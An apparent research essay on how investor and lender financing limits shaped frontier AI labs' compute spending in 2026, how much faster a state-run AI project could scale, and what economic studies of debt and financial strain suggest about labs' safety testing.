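Amazon (2026) also reported a shortfall of $42.4 billion over the full twelve months to September, compared with a surplus of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated a record $542.9 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. This was the first time since 2011 that their spending had exceeded the cash their businesses produced, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

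The five companies found the money partly by cutting purchases of their own shares by 83% while their capital spending doubled. They also raised money from outside investors, selling $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months. Alphabet increased a planned share sale to $84.75 billion in June. In November Meta announced a share sale of up to $97.5 billion, although it still had $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*.

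Shareholders plainly disliked some of this spending. Alphabet's shares fell about 10% in the hours after it reported its cash shortfall. Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026) reports that in the same results its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said capital spending would rise considerably in 2027. Managers may find it harder to spend over shareholders' objections next year. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they generate, and outsiders would have to agree to fund the difference.

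### Suppliers that borrow

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from suppliers that often borrow to build it. The suppliers' lenders therefore also influence how much the labs can spend. They consider whether the lab will be able to pay its rent, whether it can cancel its contract, and how much the supplier already owes.

Oracle, a database company that now builds data centres, has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Banks including JPMorgan Chase spent months trying to sell loans they had made for Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Many of the institutions that would normally buy such loans can lend only a limited amount to any one borrower, and they had reached their limit with Oracle. The unsold loans left the banks less room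 to make new ones.

By the autumn the difficulty had spread beyond Oracle. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others, who all said raising money for data centres had become much harder than a few months earlier. One hedge fund had turned down a deal because the customer could leave if the building was more than three months late. A large European bank had nearly reached its limit on lending to the industry, and selling old loans to make room for new ones could take five months.

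The chief executive of Ares Management, a large lender, said his firm would avoid loans secured on chips because he didn't know how to judge how fast the chips would lose value, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). He spoke on the record, unlike most of the people in these stories. Interest rates on the best-rated data-centre bonds also rose, from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7% by November. On a $10 billion loan, that adds about $200 million a year, which the supplier will try to recover from the lab in rent.

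### OpenAI's growing need for cash

OpenAI should be the lab that investors restrain most, since it spends far more than it earns. The Financial Times put its operating loss at $13.5 billion for a quarter in which Anthropic lost $567 million (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

OpenAI's cash forecasts have also been poor. In early 2025 it expected to use about $8 billion of cash in 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion later in the year and to $25 billion in early 2026, according to internal documents summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The latest forecast is $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it.

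In a company presentation that the Financial Times saw in September, OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on computing by the end of 2030 and to use up $278 billion more cash than it took in. The $122 billion it raised in March would be gone by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

OpenAI's investors appear to be offering it better terms even though it overshot a spending estimate more than fivefold. They valued the company at $852 billion in March, and in December it was reportedly seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a figure that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) marks as unverified. The investors seem to be watching revenue much more closely than spending, and they may have good reasons. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 has risen from about $62 billion to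 $105 billion since early 2026, and a company that finds more customers than it expected will need more computing to serve them.

Anthropic went public in November, but OpenAI has put off its own listing. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, and then its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing would not happen in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Others suspect that the company worried about how public investors would value its losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Both reasons could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Another private round would let OpenAI wait one or two quarters longer, according to *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. As long as private investors are this willing to fund it, OpenAI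 can choose when to go public.

### Has anyone had to cut?

There are a few cases in which a refusal stopped or moved a particular project.

In December 2025 the main backer of Oracle's largest data centres declined to finance a $10 billion site in Michigan because it was worried about Oracle's debts and AI spending. Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) summarises the Financial Times report that broke the story. A few months later lenders balked at financing an expansion in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle as the tenant, and the developer leased it to Microsoft instead.

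Abilene is the more informative of the two. The lenders' refusal took capacity away from Oracle, and so probably from OpenAI, but it didn't stop construction. The lenders were still willing to lend against rent from Microsoft. If most refusals are like this one, capital markets influence which lab gets the computing power more than how much the industry builds. That is a weaker restraint than Claim B requires, although it would still slow a lab with a weak supplier.

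In a third case, the original problem was a shortage of power, not finance, but it made money harder to find for other projects. In September 2026 Oracle gave notice that events outside its control might delay its obligations at a huge New Mexico site meant for OpenAI. Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* cites a person familiar with the deal who said the project was running a year late because of trouble getting electricity. Lenders became nervous afterwards, and SB Energy, which is building another site for OpenAI in Ohio, postponed its own stock-market listing that week.

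Despite these cases, investors supplied very large sums in the same months. Anthropic held about $132 billion before its listing and raised about $105 billion more. Even in the week Bloomberg described lenders as close to their limit, the technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars. The strain was worst for middling borrowers such as Oracle and the smaller companies that rent out chips. The richest companies could still raise what they wanted at a somewhat higher price.

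Counting refusals understates the limit, because nobody reports the orders that labs were too cautious to place. Anthropic's computing shortage last summer suggests how large this effect could be. If Anthropic books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it chose most of its computing for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of that period and a little over $5 billion near the end. The computing it used in the third quarter of 2026 cost about $10 billion. Anthropic could hardly have promised to pay that much in early 2025, and a supplier would have been rash to rely on such a promise.

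Anthropic's finances in 2025 would have stopped it from ordering much more even if it had foreseen the demand. It may not have foreseen it, and so might have ordered no more even with a government's money. Still, money seems to have been a real limit that took effect with a delay, so the cash Anthropic holds now is better evidence of how much it can scale in 2028 than of what held it back in 2026. A state lab with a large appropriation in early 2025 could have placed a bigger order, although it would still have needed a chip supplier.

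### Orders signed in good times

Anthropic is much less cautious now. Its purchase commitments grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the amended prospectus. Leases it has signed but that haven't yet begun grew from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026. Its commitments total about $895 billion and run as late as 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The total includes about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, and the sums owed to Google and Amazon.

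Anthropic has about $450 billion of cloud-computing contracts, and the Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that it can't cancel most of them. Anthropic would therefore owe between a quarter and a half of its total commitments on those contracts alone, even if it never used the computers.

About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within twelve months, and about $447.5 billion, half the total, falls due by the end of 2030. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, customers would pay it about $330 billion by the end of 2030. With its cash and the money from the listing, it would have roughly $565 billion to spend. After paying the commitments due by then, it would have less than $120 billion left for four years of salaries and all other expenses.

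So Anthropic could probably survive several years without growth. But if a price war halved its revenue, it would have about $400 billion and couldn't meet even its fixed commitments without new money. It also plans to spend between $125 and $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. The $895 billion excludes these deals because they have no fixed price. If Anthropic bought all of those chips by 2030, flat revenue wouldn't cover them, and about $450 billion would still be due after that.

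Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall. Both are ordinary warnings for a prospectus, but together they indicate that the company's commitments already limit its freedom to slow down.

These commitments make it harder for investors to slow Anthropic's growth by withholding money. Before Anthropic signed, an investor who thought it was growing too fast could have withheld money, and Anthropic would have ordered fewer chips. If an investor reaches the same view in 2029, the chips will already be installed and the rent will be due. Withholding money then would force Anthropic to look for customers faster or risk a default, which would also hurt Google and Amazon because they own its shares and expect payments from it.

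## How much faster a state could scale

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could gain about two years on companies. They assumed the project would have ample money, whereas Anthropic could hardly have afforded many more chips than it was ordering that year. They concluded that such a project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times as many as went into Grok 3, the largest model at the time. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, companies would reach that size in the second half of 2029.

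### How Berg and Ho reached their figure

They based their budget on the Apollo programme, which used about 0.8% of American GDP at its peak. In 2025, the same share was $244 billion.

1. Chips and other hardware take 80% of the budget, or about $195 billion a year.
2. Each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, so three years of purchases are worth about $780 billion at the first year's prices.
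3. At those prices a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, judging by Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The whole stock could therefore do 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
4. Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed, but chips reach only about 40% of their theoretical speed in practice. That leaves 1.4 × 10²².
5. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

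Berg and Ho's second method ignored the government's budget. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and found that the country would have computing power equal to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Using all of it for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

The second method needs no public money. Companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, more than the $195 billion in the Apollo-sized budget. The gain in speed must therefore come from how the project would use the chips.

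About half of the two-year gain comes from pooling the companies' computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much as before, which would put it about a year ahead. The other year comes mostly from using every chip for a single training run, which no private lab does. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments. To gain the full two years, a state would have to shut down the products and most of the experiments for over three months.

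Berg and Ho left out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of chips. They also point out that engineers need time to test each increase in scale, and that GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. More money wouldn't remove that delay.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity looks too low. They put it at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, and thought 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants planned for 2027 could supply it. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 29 gigawatts. More efficient chips might halve this to about 15, still twice the estimate. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed uses 40% of its full power, when it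 normally uses much more.

### What an Apollo-sized budget would add now

Private spending has since overtaken the budget in the estimate. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about three times the Apollo sum, but the comparison overstates the difference because the companies spend worldwide and not only on AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. However, other companies are building for AI too, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

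The chips have also arrived early. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year before. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. If their stock kept tripling each year, they passed the equivalent of 27 million H100s in the summer of 2026. The hardware that Berg and Ho expected a national project to have in late 2027 probably exists already, paid for with private money.

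Suppose Congress had added $244 billion to the industry's $1 trillion of spending in 2026. If the world's stock tripled again that year, from 20 million to 60 million H100 equivalents, the $1 trillion bought about 40 million of them. At the same prices, the extra money would have bought another 10 million. The world would have ended the year with 70 million, which it would otherwise have reached less than two months later.

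The effect on one lab would be larger. OpenAI will have about 7 million at the end of 2026 if its computing quadruples again. The extra 10 million would bring it to 17 million about eight months sooner than it would otherwise get there. But 10 million is a quarter of the year's output, nearly all of which already had buyers.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to supply the data, and advanced packaging to join them. Packaging held back production in late 2024, and memory became the main shortage in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, warns that the shortage could last until 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than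 half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028.

SK Hynix has plenty of cash. It is investing at least $30 billion in capacity this year and plans to return about $75 billion to shareholders, much of it from a one-off gain on another company's shares. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines. It has more reason to worry about demand falling than about funding. Its shares have lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors expect AI spending to slow. A government could help by promising to buy memory for ten years, since a lab that might fail can't make that promise convincingly.

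New factories would still take time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic dies, has decided to build another plant in Tainan and expects production in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). It is also trying to double its packaging capacity in 2027. Toolmakers now take up to eight months to deliver some equipment, and TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining over prices so that its tools arrive on time, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A richer customer could perhaps save a few months at this stage by paying more.

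The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. This would help most with logic dies, because AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a manufacturer could make more of them by making fewer phone chips. But AI chips used over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so priority there would mostly take chips from one AI developer and give them to another. The act also doesn't bind factories in Taiwan or South Korea, although the government could use it to decide which of Nvidia's customers came first.

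Memory makers can switch some production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, and they are already doing so because it pays better. AI data centres will use about 70% of the main type of computer memory this year, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. That leaves about 30% for phones, laptops and everything else, which limits how much more a state could divert with a priority order.

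### Electricity and construction

Microsoft had the money to spend, but Fitzgerald notes that in October it cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

Electricity is a common cause of delay. Data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the American grid by 2%, according to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). A large gas turbine ordered in the United States now takes roughly six years to arrive, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. Anthropic avoided part of the wait in September by paying $3.4 billion to take over orders for smaller gas generators, totalling up to 1.7 gigawatts, from a Texas company that had placed them two years earlier and apparently couldn't raise the money. The deal shortened Anthropic's wait but didn't make the manufacturer any faster.

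A government could move a state lab forward in the same way without paying. Berg and Ho suggest that it could also requisition power from nearby plants. They calculate that doing so for a project at Abilene would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity. With 15 gigawatts instead of 7.4, the share would be between 7% and 8%, a loss that Texans would probably notice.

Faster permits might save a state more time than extra money would. Shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, now threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Federal officials could overrule some of the opponents, but they couldn't quickly train electricians. The possible time saving on a single site is substantial. Elon Musk's xAI, a private company, built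 its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project.

Power may be less of a constraint than these reports suggest. TSMC sent staff to inspect American data-centre sites and their electricity supplies, and its chief executive said the cloud companies were well prepared, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC has a strong interest in judging this correctly, because it would lose money on new factories if its chips sat in warehouses. But its customers also had a strong incentive to show it their best sites.

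### Pooling what already exists

A state that merged the labs could avoid much of the wait, because the labs' chips are already running. Situational Awareness expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily and the project to "use every GPU we can find". Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 give a rough idea of how much a merger would add.

| Lab | Computing used, in millions of H100 equivalents |
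|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 |
| All five | 6.13 |

Together they had about 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI alone, a little less than Berg and Ho's figure of four to five times. OpenAI's computing was quadrupling each year, so the merger would be equivalent to about 11 months of that growth. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between AI research and other work.

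The government could go further and take every AI chip that the five largest American owners have. It would then control about eight times OpenAI's computing power, which would put it about 18 months ahead. But Meta uses some of those chips to choose advertisements, and banks and hospitals run software on others. The chips also come in several designs, so engineers would have to rewrite much of the software before training one model on all of them.

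A state can pool the labs' computing only once. At the end of 2025, the merged lab would have had about a third of the world's AI computing, so it could at most have tripled its share. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling a lab's computing from that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than half of what the federal government spends now.

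Pooling could also be expensive. Buying Anthropic at its November valuation would cost the government $1.5 trillion, or six years of the Apollo budget, before it bought any new chips. A joint venture would avoid that cost. Companies can also arrange some pooling without the state. Anthropic already rents all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year.

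### If private money leaves

Everything so far assumes that public money would add to private money, but nationalisation could drive some private money away. No government has yet taken over a frontier lab, so there is no direct evidence of how much would leave. Foreign businesses might hesitate to send their data to a lab that the American government owned. Investors might stop funding other AI companies if they thought those would be nationalised next.

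OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If both became state labs and lost all their customers and investors, taxpayers would have to pay about $90 billion a year just to keep the existing computers running. If both labs tripled their spending again in 2027, the bill would be $270 billion. That is more than the whole Apollo budget, and the labs would still be no larger than under private ownership.

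If OpenAI stopped serving users, it could use the freed computing to roughly double what it devotes to research, a gain equal to about six months of growth at its recent pace. But it would also lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips.

The wider industry matters more because it pays for most of the growth. If fear of nationalisation led companies to cut AI capital spending by a quarter, the government would need to spend about $244 billion a year to replace the lost investment. At that level of government spending, a smaller cut would leave a net gain, while a larger one would leave the industry growing more slowly than before.

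Staff could leave too. Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, while a state lab on Schneier and Sanders's plan would offer civil-service salaries. Some researchers would stay for the work, or because only the state lab had enough computers, but the government can't requisition people as it can a power plant. A joint venture with private employers would lose fewer researchers, and probably fewer customers.

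### When lifting the financing limit would speed things up

In 2026 money was easier to find than chips or power, so more money would have done little to speed up the industry as a whole. This could change quickly. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest technology companies generated $62 billion of free cash flow in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If investors refused to cover the difference, companies would order fewer chips and the shortages would ease. A state lab could then buy capacity that nobody else could afford, without taking it from another lab.

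Suppose each dollar of AI capital spending keeps buying 30% more computing every year. If investors held the world's spending at $1 trillion a year in 2027 and 2028, the world would have about 180 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028. It would have about 340 million if spending kept growing by 70% a year, as it has recently.

A government that covered the whole shortfall would bring computing forward by about 20 months, if manufacturers and power companies could keep up. It would have to spend about $700 billion in 2027 and $1.9 trillion in 2028. An Apollo-sized budget in both years would bring computing forward by about four months. Even that gain would require private companies to keep spending their $1 trillion a year.

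## What debt and the threat of failure do to safety

If investors stopped funding growth, some labs would struggle to pay for what they have already ordered. According to Claim A, a lab in that position would cut safety work, while according to Claim B, the risk of failure acts as a restraint. Both can be true of the same firm at different times, because fear of failure tends to make owners careful while they have a business worth keeping and reckless once they expect to lose it.

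### A bet with the lenders' money

Suppose a lab owes 100 at the end of the year and can repay it only with income from its next model. A careful plan, with full testing, is certain to bring in 90. A hurried plan brings in 160 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise, for an average of 76 (0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 20), which is 14 less than the careful plan.

The owners still prefer the hurried plan. Under the careful plan, the lenders take all 90 and the owners get nothing. Under the hurried plan, the owners have a 40% chance of keeping 60, which is worth 24 on average. They lose nothing more if the launch fails, because shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts. Economists call it gambling for resurrection when a firm takes a bad bet because it will fail without a win and its creditors or the public bear most of the loss.

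If the lab had no debt, its owners would bear the bad result as well as the good one, so they would compare 90 with 76 and choose the careful plan.

Now suppose the debt is still there, but the government has promised to make up whatever the lenders lose.

| Average result | Careful plan | Hurried plan |
|---|---|---|
| No debt: owners | 90 | 76 |
| Debt of 100: owners | 0 | 24 |
| Debt of 100: lenders | 90 | 52 |
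| Guaranteed debt: owners | 0 | 24 |
| Guaranteed debt: lenders | 100 | 100 |
| Guaranteed debt: government | −10 | −48 |

The guarantee doesn't change the owners' choice, but the lenders no longer care which plan the owners follow. Without the guarantee, the hurried plan costs the lenders 38. They could pay the owners 25 to follow the careful plan and still be 13 better off, or they could insist from the start on a right to take control when the lab gets into trouble. With the guarantee, they have no reason to do either, so the government itself would have to supervise the lab.

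Guaranteeing a private lab's debts is therefore quite different from owning the lab. A government that owned a debt-free lab outright would face the choice in the table's first row, and if it cared only about money, it would choose the careful plan. If it only guaranteed a private lab's debts, the choice would be made by shareholders, who gain from the gamble.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives a general account of the costs that arise when the people who control a firm use other people's money. Lenders foresee that owners may gamble, so they charge more, and the owners bear that cost. In the example, lenders who expected the hurried plan would lend only about 52 in return for a promise to repay 100. Owners who want better terms have to accept audits or limits on what they do.

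That protection is strongest when a firm needs a new loan. A lab that signed its contracts in a good year keeps those terms even if its business later does badly. Take-or-pay contracts work much like debt in this respect.

### Owners with something to lose

The example so far ends after a year, so it leaves out the main reason owners fear failure, which is that they would lose the lab. Suppose the lab owes 90 instead of 100, and will be worth another 50 to its owners if it pays its debts. The careful plan earns just enough to pay the debt and keep the lab open, so it is worth 50 to them. The hurried plan gives them a 40% chance of 120, which is worth 48. They choose the careful plan because it keeps the lab open.

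If the debt is 91, the careful plan leaves the lab 1 short of repaying it. The lab closes and its owners get nothing, while the hurried plan is still worth almost 48 to them. The threat of failure therefore encourages care only when care helps the firm survive. In practice, lenders would probably forgive the missing 1, so real firms are unlikely to change course this abruptly.

A rescue could restore that connection. With a debt of 100, suppose the government covers the missing 10, but only for a lab that followed the careful plan. The careful plan would then be worth 50 to the owners and the hurried plan 44, so they would take care. If the government would also save the lab after a failed gamble, the hurried plan would be worth 74 and they would hurry. So the rescue encourages care only if the government can tell which plan the lab followed and would let a careless lab close. It is hard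 to believe that the government would let the lab close, for the same reasons that funders keep paying for bad projects.

Debt can also reduce safety work without anyone gambling. *Optimal Ownership* (Hu, Yang and Zhu, 2025) describes debt overhang, in which owners pay the full cost of a new investment but share the gains with creditors, so they typically invest later than would be best for the firm. A lab's owners might therefore delay a testing programme. They might also delay buying chips, and the same debt would then slow scaling and make each model less safe.

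### Harm larger than the firm

Lenders agree to take a risk and can charge for it, unlike people harmed by a lab's AI system. Those people can sue afterwards, but a lab can't pay out more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 exactly as it would treat one costing $30,000. The firm will take too little care and will also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

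Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and cuts a lab's chance of causing a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The test prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. But a lab with only $20 billion to lose would save $20 million in expected damages, so it would skip the test.

How much a lab must have at stake before the test pays for itself depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a lab pays for any harm it causes, and the threshold is $50 billion. Under a negligence rule, it falls to $25 billion, because a lab that had run the test would owe nothing. Shavell shows that negligence has this advantage in general, because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely. For AI, though, courts would first have to decide which tests a careful lab runs.

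By this argument, a rich lab should be safer than a poor one. Anthropic's shareholders had about $1.5 trillion to lose in November 2026, which is more than the damage from most imaginable accidents. But a catastrophe that killed millions would do more damage than that. Much of the $1.5 trillion also depends on future growth, so the owners would have less to lose just when revenue pressure was at its worst.

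Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance. A lab that had to pay a premium equal to its expected harm would think harder about whether to build a dangerous model at all. It would also build the model more carefully if the insurer could see how much care it took and priced the policy accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured lab might take less care than an uninsured one, which at least stands to lose its own assets. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear of this effect. Shavell also considers letting only firms with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity, but this would shut out some firms that ought to be allowed in.

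A government that promised to pay a private lab's damages would be insuring it without charging a premium. The promise could make the lab less careful and would give it no reason to hesitate before building the model. A state lab would have a richer owner than any private lab, but its managers wouldn't pay the damages themselves, and the legislature could limit who could sue.

### Airlines

Airlines are useful for studying these effects because they can't easily hide accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared their accidents with their operating margins the year before. She adjusted for the length and location of their flights, their experience and the general safety of flying in each year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At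 the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This is evidence against the explanation that competent managers produce both profits and safety.

The relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample. She found no clear effect of profit on accidents among the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. Frontier labs resemble the large airlines in their access to money, but no regulator inspects them the way the FAA inspects airlines.

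Rose couldn't tell whether the less profitable airlines were gambling or had run short of money for maintenance. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) summarises a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. The owners of such firms have the least to lose from a gamble.

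Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Accidents were therefore most likely when airlines were close to their goals, perhaps because a small saving could then decide whether managers reached them. This doesn't refute the worked example, since an airline can miss its goal without being near bankruptcy, but it is evidence against any simple rule that safety falls as profits fall.

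### Injuries and product recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009, matching government records for each site with its parent company's accounts. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the following year rose by 5.6% of the average. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of the effect of safety inspections that end in fines.

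A link between debt and injuries is weak evidence that debt causes injuries, because companies with heavy machinery may both borrow more and injure more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore used three events that changed the cash flow of some companies but not of similar ones: a tax holiday in 2004, the start of the financial crisis, and large movements in oil prices. On the whole, companies that gained cash had fewer injuries and companies that lost it had more, especially if they already had high debts. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8% to 12%. The three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

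The cuts don't seem to have been financially wise either. A company's value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. Insurance Journal (2016) quotes Wardlaw's explanation that companies short of cash often pay their debts "at the expense of softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or appears only in the long run.

Investors' expectations can have a similar effect on companies in no danger of failing. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The study used more than 35,000 yearly records from workplaces at 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat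 forecasts, against one in 27 at the others, as OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports. That makes the rate roughly 12% higher. The extra injuries came with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training.

The difference was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Caskey and Ozel point out in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. A government may therefore be able to make a lab more careful without owning it, by requiring a good safety record before buying from it.

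Product recalls are closer to the AI case, because the people at risk are customers. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of default, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt falling due at the onset of the financial crisis also had more recalls. Few of them could have foreseen the crisis when they borrowed, so bad management is a less likely explanation. A lab whose minimum payments to suppliers fell due during a slump in AI demand would be in much the same position.

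### Findings that point the other way

Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, which found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They reply that its sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule an inspector would check. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why indebted companies had fewer violations. Cohn and Wardlaw mention one possible reason, which is that a constant shortage of money forces a company to run its operations well.

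Attention from financial markets can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and the effect is strongest where internal governance is weak. Managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts are present. Both this and Caskey and Ozel's result can be true, since analysts may set the forecast that managers strain to meet and also notice when something goes wrong.

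Lenders protect safety less reliably than the worked example implies. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks a condition of its loan and its creditors gain more control. The lenders in the example wanted care because the hurried plan put their own money at risk. But when a company cuts training, the savings can go towards repaying the loan while the workers bear the injuries, so the lenders have reason to favour the cut.

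Money may also matter less when a danger is new. Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found that workplace COVID infection rates in 2020 were unrelated to how financially constrained the employer was, but rose with the employer's injury rate before the pandemic. Habits and organisation seem to have mattered more than money when companies faced an unfamiliar danger, and dealing with unfamiliar dangers is a large part of a safety team's work at a frontier lab.

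### How much applies to AI labs

Most of this research measures fairly common harms that the company partly pays for through wages, compensation or lost sales, so a manufacturer with spare cash has a financial reason to prevent them. An AI disaster might happen once or never, and most of its victims might have no connection with the lab, so a lab with plenty of cash could still see no profit in another month of testing. Removing financial strain would therefore probably do less for AI safety than it does for factory safety, unless the people who run the lab wanted the testing for its own sake.

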